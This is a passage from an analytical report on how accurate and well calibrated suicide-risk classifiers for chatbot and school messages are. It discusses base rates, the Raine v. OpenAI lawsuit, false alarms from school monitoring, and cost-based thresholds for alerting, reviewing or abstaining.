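| System and test messages | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags when 50% are crises | At 2% (projected) | At 0.5% (projected) |
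|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter, Verily messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 71.6% | 38.3% |
| OpenAI moderation, Verily messages | 41.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.5% | 67.8% |
| Verily filter, NVIDIA messages | 98.2% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| OpenAI moderation, NVIDIA messages | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 15.1% | 4.2% |

Almost all of the filter's flags on Verily's own messages are correct, but only about seven in ten would be if crises made up 2% of the messages. On NVIDIA's messages, a 2% crisis rate would reduce the share of correct flags from seven in eight to one in eight. If crises were as rare as OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of users, the same error rates would give a positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) of about 16% on Verily's messages and 1% on NVIDIA's.

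OpenAI's service appears to do better on Verily's messages because it flagged only one of the 900 non-crisis messages. It also missed 523 of the 900 crisis messages, partly because it wasn't designed for all of Verily's categories. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, so at a base rate of 0.5%, the researchers estimate that anywhere from 30% to 95% of OpenAI's flags would be correct. If the true false-alarm rate were one in 1,000, a tester would need about 100,000 non-crisis messages to see 100 false alarms.

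Verily's messages were also easy to classify. Of the crisis messages, 91% were explicit, while the non-crisis ones covered topics such as appointments, insurance and picking up medication. None of the listed non-crisis categories covers people who are distressed but safe, probably the most likely source of false alarms. The two clinicians who labelled the messages had an agreement score of 0.99, compared with 0.81 for Shing's experts on real forum users, which suggests that the set contains almost no borderline messages.

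All the messages were in English, none had a surrounding conversation, and none came from a real user of a service. The lower percentages in the table are therefore projections from constructed tests. To measure how often flags are right in use, a company would need reviewers to check a random sample of live flags. To find misses, it would also need to sample unflagged users, and in the million-user example reviewers would read the conversations of about 6,600 of them for each miss they found. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the filter would raise too many false alarms to act without human oversight.

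### Asking a language model how sure it is

A developer who prompts a language model to rate messages can also ask it for its confidence as a percentage. Michael and colleagues tested such percentages from 11 models, the newest from 2025, on trivia, science, logic, reading and other questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

The models were most overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on some easy ones. In one test, researchers gave each model a person's sex and current age and asked for a guess at the age at death, along with the chance that the guess fell within a given number of years. They then compared the stated chance with official life tables. For guesses within one year, the stated chance averaged 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. Models that reason at length before answering had an average expected calibration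 error of 0.037 on this test, compared with 0.150 for the others.

None of Michael's questions involved mental-health text. But the best model in *Beyond the Flag* was right about 59% of the time when choosing among four risk levels. Michael's models were right about as often on the logic questions, where they tended to be overconfident. If the pattern carries over, a model's stated confidence will be most inflated for the middle risk levels, where it makes the most mistakes. Anyone who wants to display these confidence percentages should first plot a reliability diagram using clinicians' labels, and plot a new one whenever the model changes.

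One diagram for all users can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose half of the messages scored 0.30 come from adults and half from teenagers, and 20% of the adults' messages and 40% of the teenagers' are cases. Overall, 30% are cases, so the score looks perfectly calibrated even though it is too high for adults and too low for teenagers. The same can happen with dialects and languages. Michael's questions and Verily's messages were all in English, so neither study can show whether calibration holds in another language. A developer would need enough labelled cases from each group to plot separate diagrams.

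Some published claims of good calibration rest on too little data. In *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 602 Chinese patients with depression, aged 15 to 24, for 30 days after treatment. They used questionnaires and clinical data, not messages, to predict suicide attempts or deaths, and described the final model as well calibrated. Only 30 patients had such an event, nine of them in the test set. In that set, the event rate was 20% in the model's high-risk group and 3.6% among everyone else, which implies three of 15 patients and six of 166. One more or one fewer event in the high-risk group would have changed its rate to 27% or 13%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the model is not ready for clinical use.

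### The case against risk categories

Researchers and health bodies disagree about whether clinicians should try to predict suicidal behaviour at all. Most of the evidence comes from using health records to predict deaths or self-harm that led to hospital treatment. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) pooled 102 models covering about 20 million people, of whom 106,902 died by suicide. The models rated 44% of those who died as high risk. In the 36 cohort studies, only 2.8% of the people rated high risk died by suicide, so about 34 in 35 high-risk ratings were false positives. The analysis did not count suicide attempts, so some of the people behind those false positives may have attempted suicide and survived.

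These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy, because their makers tested them on the same data they had used to build them. Machine learning was not clearly better than clinicians' judgement either. People whom it rated high risk had 11.6 times the odds of dying by suicide compared with everyone else. The ratio for clinicians' judgement was 4.7, but the margins of error overlapped. Corke and colleagues suggest that most of the uncertainty about suicide may be aleatoric, in which case even a vast amount of data about a person would not improve the forecast much.

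*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of machine learning models, with hospital-treated self-harm and death by suicide as outcomes. The positive predictive value was 6% for suicide and 16% to 17% for self-harm. In the cohort studies, the models rated as low risk more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide. The reviewers judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

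Several of the studies reported much better figures because their samples had an artificially high proportion of cases. For example, Edgcomb and colleagues (2023) tested a model of self-harm in children on a sample in which 47.3% were cases, and 90.3% of the model's flags were correct. At the 2.1% base rate that the reviewers took from the cohort studies of self-harm, about 18% of its flags would be correct.

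Spittal and colleagues also calculated how often a high-risk rating would be right in different populations over a year. In their pooled results, such a rating multiplied the odds by 6.5 to 9.9, depending on the outcome and the type of study.

| Outcome and population | Base rate | Correct if a flag multiplies the odds by 10 | Correct if it multiplies them by 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
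| Suicide, after leaving psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20.1% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13.2% | 43.2% |
| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 16.9% | 50.5% |
| Self-harm, after leaving psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41.0% | 77.7% |
| Self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 65.6% | 90.5% |

Even if the hypothetical chatbot classifier's flags multiplied the odds of death in the general population by 90, as they do the odds of severity, less than 1% of the flags would be correct. A text classifier is unlikely to keep that multiplier when the outcome changes from severity to death, because detecting what someone has written is much easier than forecasting what they will do.

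Health bodies in England now advise against risk categories. In 2022 NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the health service, published its self-harm guideline, NG225. According to *Managing risk and safety planning within mental health services*, a letter to practitioners, the guideline recommends that clinicians not use risk tools, or categories of low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. Under the guideline, they should instead focus on what the person needs and how to keep them safe, as the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* reports.

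NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) takes the same position for mental health services generally, because suicidal impulses can change within minutes. A label that stays on a record, or on a chatbot account, soon goes out of date. NHS England adds that four in five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services had been rated as low or no risk at their last contact.

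That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 patients, clinicians rate 95,000 as low risk and 5,000 as high risk. If one in 1,000 low-risk patients and five in 1,000 high-risk patients die by suicide, there are 95 deaths in the first group and 25 in the second. The low-risk group then accounts for 79% of the deaths, even though clinicians correctly identified a group with five times the risk. The figure still shows why a low rating is a bad reason to send somebody away.

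Some critics also overstate what a low positive predictive value means. The *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023), which asked training bodies to follow the NICE guideline, put the figure for risk tools at under 5% and concluded that the tools are wrong over 95% of the time. That error rate applies only to the people the tools rate as high risk. The invented classifier is wrong about 88% of the people it flags but still classifies about 99% of all users correctly.

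### The case for calibrated probabilities

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that critics have discredited risk categories but wrongly concluded that all forecasting fails. A category assigns everyone in it the same risk, and separates people with similar risks who fall on either side of a threshold. A probability avoids both problems. Doctors already use probabilities for heart disease, where the Framingham score estimates a patient's chance of developing it within ten years.

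Fazel helped develop OxSATS, the model the article defends. OxSATS uses 11 facts about a person who has come to hospital after self-harm to estimate their chance of dying by suicide within 12 months. Its makers developed it with the records of more than 37,000 people in Sweden, and its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on people outside the development sample. Many older scales give no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Spittal's review, published the following year, pooled several measures of accuracy but none of calibration, so it doesn't address this part of the argument.

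Seyedsalehi and Fazel also say that whether a positive predictive value is "too low" depends on what the prediction is for. They cite an economic analysis of American primary care that considered using a model with 95% specificity to offer patients safety planning and a telephone call. The offer would be cost-effective if as few as 0.8% of flagged patients went on to attempt suicide, or if as few as 0.07% died by suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the thresholds would be 1.7% for attempts or 0.2% for deaths.

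They recommend judging models by net benefit, which subtracts false alarms from true flags after weighting the false alarms by how much they matter. If a response is worth making whenever the chance of a case is at least *t*, then:

net benefit = true flags − false flags × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Researchers usually divide the result by the number of people. For a helpline message that is worth showing at a 1% chance, the million-user example gives 1,350 − 9,985 × 0.0101, or about 1,249. For an intrusive response that is justified only at 20%, it gives 1,350 − 9,985 × 0.25, or about −1,146. The same flags are therefore good enough for showing the helpline message but would do more harm than good if used to trigger the intrusive response. Choosing the threshold *t* requires weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm, which no calibration method can do.

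Spittal and colleagues object that a cost-effective programme can still miss most of the people it is meant for. The two sides can interpret the same result differently. In a study of American mental health visits by Simon and colleagues (2018), which the review includes, the 5% with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the deaths by suicide in the following 90 days, which makes that group worth attention. But only about 0.3% of the predictions of death came true in that time, and about half of the deaths occurred outside the group.

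Calibration wouldn't change how many of those deaths fell in the top 5%. Platt scaling and isotonic regression convert the scores without reversing anyone's place in the order, so the same people stay at the top. Calibration does change the statement that goes with the rating. "A 0.3% chance of death within 90 days" invites a different response than "high risk" does, and it is more honest. Seyedsalehi and Fazel have the better argument on this point.

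They have not shown that stating the probability helps anyone. They acknowledge that they know of no study testing whether using a suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes, and they call for trials. Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, also object that the review behind NICE's recommendations, *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022), included very little evidence. That is a reason to doubt how firmly NICE can rule out prediction, but it doesn't show that prediction improves outcomes.

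### Are false positives really false?

A person can count as a false positive and still be at raised risk. In *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?*, Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023) trained a model to identify adolescents who reported ever having attempted suicide, using questionnaires that 11,369 Norwegian adolescents filled in at school in 1992. The false positives were adolescents the model flagged who had reported no attempt.

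Two years later, the adolescents answered again. At 60% specificity, the false positives were 2.96 times as likely to report a first attempt as the adolescents the model had correctly left unflagged. At 97.5% specificity, they were 7.22 times as likely. At this stricter threshold, the false positives also resembled the true cases more closely in depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Haghish and colleagues argue that prevention programmes should include the false positives.

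This finding does not make the models in the two meta-analyses any more accurate. In Norway, "false" meant that the person had reported no past attempt, so they could still make one later. In Corke's and Spittal's reviews, "false" meant that the predicted death or self-harm had not happened during follow-up. A person can also be several times as likely as others to attempt suicide and still be unlikely to do so. If 2% of the unflagged adolescents reported a first attempt, a rate 7.22 times as high would be about 14%, and the other 86% would have reported none. The Norwegian study relied on self-reports and did not cover deaths or messages to a chatbot.

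It does suggest that a company shouldn't treat every false alarm as a wasted response. Someone who had no suicidal intent when they wrote a message may still be depressed or lonely, and could welcome a question or an offer of help. That argument supports a mild response, but not sending the police to someone's home on a 12% chance.

### What carries over to flags on text

The hospital evidence applies only partly to chatbots. Spittal and colleagues recommend that every patient treated for self-harm get a needs assessment and proper aftercare, whatever their predicted risk. A hospital can do this because its patients have already come for help. A chatbot company can't have a clinician assess 900 million users, so it has to select conversations. Selecting them by what people have written is closer to noticing a patient who asks for help than to forecasting a death from health records. The NICE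 recommendations, as the letter lists them, do not forbid this, but using a "low" label to withhold help from someone who had asked for it would conflict with them.

A company can also check a probability about the text. If a flag means that clinicians would rate 30% of such messages as high risk, the company can have clinicians read a few hundred of them and count how many they rate that way. It can't convert that 30% into a chance of death, because even the patients whom staff in Stockholm had rated as high risk in person seldom died by suicide during follow-up. A company whose only evidence is labelled text therefore has no basis for estimating the probability of attempts or deaths, and it should state that the number beside its flags refers to clinicians' ratings.

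## The harms of missed cases and false alarms

The probability at which a service should act depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A missed case can leave a person in danger without help, while a false alarm can bring the police to the home of a student who was not in danger.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The parents' main claims are that OpenAI designed the chatbot defectively, failed to warn users properly and so caused Adam's death (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

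Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* gives an unusually detailed record of one person's flags. The family's lawyers allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The lawyers say that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations or sent messages to a human reviewer, but chose not to use these measures for suicide and self-harm. They also say that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics.

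OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said he had told ChatGPT that his recurring suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

In *Order Re*, dated 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California coordinated the case with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI and paused all twelve until the courts named a trial judge. OpenAI had supported coordination, and Matthew Raine had opposed it. By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths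 Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

The claims against OpenAI depend partly on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that product liability law traditionally doesn't apply to services. A ruling that ChatGPT is a service could end some of the claims without settling whether OpenAI should have responded differently to the flags.

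### A flag without a response

If the lawyers' count of flags and OpenAI's count of referrals are both right, the software detected signs of self-harm hundreds of times and the chatbot suggested help more than 100 times, but no person stepped in. A test of the classifier would count the flagged messages as successes. A confidence score can protect users only if the company has decided how to respond at that score and what to do next if the first response doesn't work.

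In another lawsuit, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that he raised suicide with ChatGPT 23 days before he died and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). In seven other lawsuits, families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for activity related to gun violence but did not report her (Michigan Public, 2026).

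The figures in the Raine complaint also show how many messages a threshold can exclude when it is applied to each message separately. A reviewer who saw only messages scoring above 90% would have seen 23 of the 377, and one who saw only those above 50% would have missed more than half. Even the 90% threshold would have identified Adam Raine eventually, but a rule that also counted moderate scores might have done so sooner.

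Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose that people at risk send a certain kind of message five times as often as other people do, and that the odds of being at risk are 1 to 666, as in the earlier chatbot example. After one such message, the odds are 5 to 666, a probability of about 0.7%. If four such messages were independent evidence, the odds would be 625 to 666 (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625), a probability of about 48%.

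Messages from the same person are rarely independent, however. Someone writing a novel about a bereaved detective might send 20 messages of this kind in an evening, and the twentieth would add almost no evidence of risk beyond the first, so a developer can't simply multiply the odds. Clinicians could instead review the histories of a sample of users and label who was at risk. The developer could then check what share of people with, say, five middling flags in a week were given that label.

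The developer also has to choose whether to track the number of flags or the share of messages flagged. The Raines' lawyers say that Adam's use of ChatGPT grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The share of his messages that the system flagged may therefore have changed little, even as the weekly number of flags rose at least sixfold. A monitor that tracked only the share could have missed the increase.

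Scoring each item by itself also leaves out the context of earlier messages. According to the complaint, an image that Adam uploaded on the day he died scored 0% for self-harm, despite months of flagged messages. The lawyers cite a similar weakness in the chatbot's own safeguards. In OpenAI's tests on requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had a success rate of 100% on single prompts but only 73.5% in longer conversations.

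A pattern in one person's record is easy to see after a death. Before adopting a rule such as "send the conversation to a reviewer after 20 flags in a week", a company would need to know how many other users meet it. OpenAI's estimate implies that more than a million people a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A rule that would have picked out Adam Raine might also pick out many thousands of people who are already getting help or who write about suicide for other reasons.

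### False alarms in schools

Schools in the United States already act on automated flags. Fortune (2025) reports that about 1,500 districts use software from the company Gaggle to monitor the online activity of roughly six million students.

Companies that sell such software rarely publish their false-alarm rates, but the Associated Press obtained data on one district, Lawrence in Kansas, through a public records request. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms about homework. One former student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health".

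The share of Gaggle's alerts that deserve attention, if it is a third, isn't directly comparable with the 12% of the hypothetical chatbot classifier's flags that are right. Gaggle also looks for violence and nudity, and an alert can deserve attention without being an emergency. Officials in Lawrence said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If there were 50, all in those ten months, about 4% of alerts concerned an imminent threat. The data also can't show how many at-risk students the software missed.

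The harm of a false alarm depends heavily on the response. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been in real danger, so the 72 cases were not necessarily all false alarms. Florida law lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, told the AP that a very high number of children remember such an evaluation as traumatic, though he gave no figures.

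The most severe response in Lurye's article followed a flag for violence. A 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing people in a school chat. Police arrested her the same morning, and her mother says officers strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the software as intended and should have treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But a company that sells alerts can foresee that some customers will pass them to the police, particularly in states such as Tennessee that require schools to report threats of mass violence immediately.

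A flag can also reveal something a student had reason to keep private. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, cites a Center for Democracy & Technology report that school monitoring has exposed details of students' sexuality against their wishes. Mathias Habib's mother believes a warning could have saved her son, but a similar warning could make matters worse for a teenager whose parents would react with anger or throw them out. The message alone seldom gives a classifier enough information to distinguish between these situations.

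Records can leak as well. The school district in Vancouver, Washington, apologised for releasing documents about its students, according to Fortune.

Against these harms, Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. The digital-rights group EFF objects that the company designed the measure itself. The figure also looks implausibly high. It comes to about 1,000 lives a year, but at the annual suicide rate of 0.01% that Spittal and colleagues used for the general population, only about 600 of six million people would die by suicide each year. The software may still have saved some lives, but the Knight Institute, citing the AP, notes that no independent research has confirmed that such products work.

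### Admission when doctors disagree

In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) examined the effects of involuntary hospitalisation in borderline cases. Their *FAQ about Involuntary Hospitalization* cites an estimate of about 1.2 million involuntary admissions a year in the United States. Stays can be long because hospitals can ask a court for an extension, which judges grant in roughly 40% of cases.

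Doctors admit the patients who seem to be in the most danger, so more deaths among admitted patients wouldn't show that admission had harmed anyone. The researchers therefore relied on the fact that patients were assigned to doctors at random and that some doctors admit more readily than others. Their data came from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, as Bolotnyy, Emanuel and Welle (2025) explain in a shorter article, also called *A Danger to Self and Others*.

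To illustrate the method, suppose a strict doctor and a lenient doctor each evaluate 1,000 randomly assigned people. The strict doctor admits 800 and the lenient doctor admits 600. Because the two groups were alike at the start, any difference in later deaths that is too large to be chance should come from the 200 extra admissions. If 12 of the strict doctor's patients and 10 of the lenient doctor's die in the following months, the extra admissions led to two more deaths, an increase of one percentage point among those 200 people.

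That reasoning assumes that the strict doctor would admit everyone the lenient doctor would, and that the doctors affect later outcomes only through their admission decisions. If strict doctors also gave worse advice to the people they sent home, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting harm to the hospital.

*Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* reports that, for patients whom some doctors would admit and others would not, involuntary hospitalisation significantly increased the likelihood of death by suicide or overdose in the following months. It also increased the likelihood of criminal charges. The researchers also looked at earnings and housing, which are plausible routes to harm because someone on a locked ward can't go to work and may fall behind on the rent.

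The result does not apply to patients whom every doctor would admit, who may well benefit from admission. It comes from a single county, where the courts, hospitals and services after discharge may differ from those elsewhere. The measure of death includes overdoses, which can be accidental, so it covers more than suicide. All the patients had reached a doctor who had to decide whether to admit them, and most people whose messages a chatbot flags never reach that point.

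Even so, a series of cautious decisions can take someone from an uncertain flag to a hospital ward. A reviewer who can't tell whether a message is serious calls the police to be safe. The officers can't tell either, so they take the person to hospital, where a doctor who is also unsure admits them. Each of them can reasonably expect the next person to correct a mistake. If admission does harm in borderline cases, calling the police was not the safe choice.

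### When people stop writing

Lurye quotes Shahar Pasch, a Florida lawyer, who says students often don't realise how closely schools watch chats they think are private. A student's friends will realise it after that student is arrested or forced into hospital, and anyone who expects an honest message to bring the police has a reason not to send it.

Some users have already objected to being monitored. According to the Knight Institute, student journalists in Lawrence persuaded their school to exclude their files from Gaggle's monitoring, arguing that the monitoring would discourage critical reporting. Student journalists and artists at Lawrence High School later sued the district in federal court, and the Lawrence Journal-World quotes them calling the monitoring "drag-net searches and seizures". Human review can also reduce trust. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of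 Private Chats* reports a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI lets outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

These disputes show that people object to monitoring, but not how many would hide suicidal thoughts because of it. Even a small number could matter. In the example of a million chatbot users, the classifier flags 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk and misses 150. Suppose reports of police visits lead 10% of the people at risk, or 150 people, to stop writing about their suicidal thoughts. The classifier can't flag them, and it still misses 10% of the other 1,350, or 135 people. This raises the total missed from 150 to 285.

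The company might not notice if intrusive responses led users to stop mentioning suicidal thoughts. The classifier would have the same sensitivity as before when tested on the messages people still send. Fewer people at risk would be flagged, which managers could mistake for a sign that users were doing better. To detect the problem, a company could introduce a stronger response for some randomly chosen users before others, tell those users about it, and compare how often each group mentions suicidal thoughts. An anonymous survey could then ask people what they had left out. Without such evidence, the company should at least count some loss of trust among the harms of each intrusive false alarm.

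### The threshold for acting

Suppose first that a service can only act or do nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the flagged person is a case. Let C_FA be the harm that the response does to someone who didn't need it (a false alarm), and let C_M be the harm that the response would have prevented in someone who needed it (a miss).

If the service acts, it does harm only when the person is not a case, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FA. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C_M. Acting is better when

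(1 − *p*) × C_FA < *p* × C_M

Adding *p* × C_FA to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the threshold:

*p* > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_M)

For example, suppose the response is a message from a counsellor. If C_FA is 4 and C_M is 100, the threshold is 4 ÷ 104, or about 3.8%. At a probability of 5%, sending the message has an expected harm of 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, and not sending it has an expected harm of 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the counsellor should send it. At 3%, the expected harms are 3.88 and 3, so it is better not to send it.

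The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. Weighting them 1 and 25 gives the same threshold as weighting them 4 and 100, so setting it doesn't require an absolute value for a life. Someone still has to decide how many unnecessary messages would be as bad as one missed case, which is 25 in this example. This threshold is the *t* in the formula for net benefit.

The threshold applies to a calibrated probability, not a raw score. At a base rate of 0.15%, the earlier message with a score of 0.80 had only a 0.6% chance of being a case, well below the 3.8% threshold.

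The probability and the harm must also refer to the same event. If *p* is the chance that clinicians would rate a message as high risk, C_M is the average harm that the response would prevent among everyone with that rating. Suppose that a death counts as 10,000 units of harm, that one in 100 people rated high risk would otherwise die by suicide, and that the response would prevent all of these deaths. Then C_M is 100, leaving aside other harms. Using 10,000 instead would lower the threshold from 3.8% to 0.04%, and the service would send counsellors to almost everyone.

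### A helpline link and a police visit

Responses differ in how much harm they do and how much they prevent, so each needs its own threshold. The harm values in this table are invented.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline link | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
| Ask a counsellor to write to the user | 4 | 100 | 3.8% |
| Send the police | 25 | 100 | 20% |

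An unnecessary link briefly irritates the user. Failing to show a link when it is needed also does little harm, because many people would ignore it. An unnecessary police visit can frighten the person, reveal private thoughts to their family and lead to a hospital stay. A notice to a parent, such as those Meta and OpenAI send, would need its own row in the table.

Given these harms, a 12% chance of being correct, the average for the hypothetical classifier's flags, is enough to justify a link and a message from a counsellor but not a police visit. A company that used a single threshold for all three responses would either withhold links from people who could use them or send police to people who don't need them.

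The thresholds also lead to different responses to the two "moderate" messages from the start of the report. If their probabilities are calibrated and a case means high risk, the message with probabilities (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) has a 5% chance of being a case, and the one with (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) has a 45% chance. The first chance is high enough for a counsellor to write, and the second exceeds the threshold for a police visit.

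But it would be unwise to send police because of the second message when asking the user a question might resolve the uncertainty within a minute. The formula only compares acting now with doing nothing, so it ignores the value of finding out more. It also assumes that a response works for everyone who needs it. Suppose a case with no response leads to 100 units of harm, and a counsellor's message prevents this harm one time in ten. A miss then adds only 10 units of harm on average, and the threshold rises from 3.8% to 4 ÷ 14, or about 29%.

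A response can also harm people who are at risk. Suppose involuntary admission makes death more likely for patients about whom doctors disagree. In that group it does more harm than it prevents, so the threshold formula no longer applies, and even certainty that such a patient was at risk would not justify admission. The service would need a different response that helps people at risk, because raising the threshold for police visits would not solve this problem.

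### Who should set the costs

A company that decides for itself how to weigh misses against false alarms has conflicting interests. The user suffers most of the harm from a false alarm, and the user and their family suffer most of the harm from a miss. The company loses money largely through lawsuits and lost customers. The Raine lawsuit gives OpenAI a reason to escalate more often. But a company also loses business if users feel watched, and the Raines' lawyers accuse OpenAI of putting engagement before safety. Neither pressure reliably leads to the threshold best for users.

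Clinicians can estimate how often a response helps and what harm it does, but they have no special authority to decide how many needless police visits are worth one prevented death. People who have lived through a suicidal crisis, particularly those the police have visited, should help make that judgement, as should families who have lost someone. They may disagree, and a police visit is more dangerous for some users than for others. An independent body or a regulator could collect their views and publish the ratio that a company must use for each response.

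Anyone who chooses a threshold implicitly judges how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. At a threshold of *t*, a false alarm counts as *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) times as bad as a miss. At 50%, a common default in software, the two count as equally bad. Krishnan and colleagues gave the label "Attempt", which calls for an emergency response, to scores above 0.70. If those scores were calibrated probabilities, the cutoff would imply that a needless emergency response is 2.3 times as bad as a missed emergency. The researchers did not claim this, but a company that adopted the cutoff would be acting as if it were true.

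Anne Costello, a school board member in Lawrence, defended monitoring in general terms, saying, "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good." Stating the terms of the trade would let others challenge them. Suppose some of the people consulted think a miss is ten times as bad as an unnecessary message from a counsellor, and others think it is 100 times as bad. The first group would want a counsellor to message users whose estimated risk is above 9.1%, while the second would set the threshold at 1%. They agree about users above or below that range, so they need to argue only about those in between.

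## Rules for declining to classify uncertain cases

The threshold C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_M) applies when a service must either act on a flag or ignore it. Software can also abstain, giving no risk label because its prediction is too uncertain, and defer the decision to a person. Abstaining takes a reviewer's time and lets a stranger read a private conversation. A rule for abstaining has to weigh both against the errors that a review would prevent.

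### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that recognises characters should decline to name one, in papers that *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) still cites. Suppose that a wrong label costs 1 and abstaining costs *c*. If the most likely label has probability *m*, giving that label has an expected cost of 1 − *m*, the chance that it is wrong. Abstaining is at least as good when 1 − *m* ≥ *c*, which is the same as

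*m* ≤ 1 − *c*

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives this form of the rule for any number of labels. If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the system assigns a label only when its probability is above 80%. It would label the message with probabilities (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) "moderate" and abstain on the one with (0.45, 0.10, 0.45).

The system's probability estimates have to be accurate mainly near the cutoffs. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision when the cutoff is 0.80.

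In this simple form, the rule counts every error as equally bad. A service that screens for suicide risk needs a version that counts a miss as worse than a false alarm.

### Do nothing, alert or review

In the earlier example of a counsellor's message, a miss cost 100 and a false alarm cost 4. We now add a review that costs 1 and assume, for now, that the reviewer is always right. For a message whose writer has a probability *p* of being a case, the service can do nothing, alert a counsellor who writes to the user at once, or send the message to the reviewer first.

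Doing nothing has an expected loss of 100*p*, an immediate alert has an expected loss of 4 × (1 − *p*), and a review has a loss of 1 whatever the probability. Review is therefore better than doing nothing when *p* is above 1% (100*p* > 1), and better than an immediate alert when *p* is below 75% (4 × (1 − *p*) > 1). Between 1% and 75%, the service should ask the reviewer.

Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose that the reviewer misses 20% of cases and wrongly confirms 10% of non-cases. The expected cost of a review is then

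1 + 0.20 × 100*p* + 0.10 × 4 × (1 − *p*) = 1.4 + 19.6*p*

Setting this equal to 100*p* gives a lower limit of about 1.7%, and setting it equal to 4 × (1 − *p*) gives an upper limit of about 11%. The table shows the expected costs at four probabilities.

| Action | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 45% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 5 | 45 | 90 |
| Alert at once | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
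| Review, perfect reviewer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Review, fallible reviewer | 1.5 | 2.4 | 10.2 | 19.0 |

The upper limit falls so far because the fallible reviewer dismisses one real case in five. At a probability of 45%, those dismissals do much more harm than the needless messages that the review prevents. If the loss assigned to a review by this person were more than about 2.7, review would not be the best choice at any probability.

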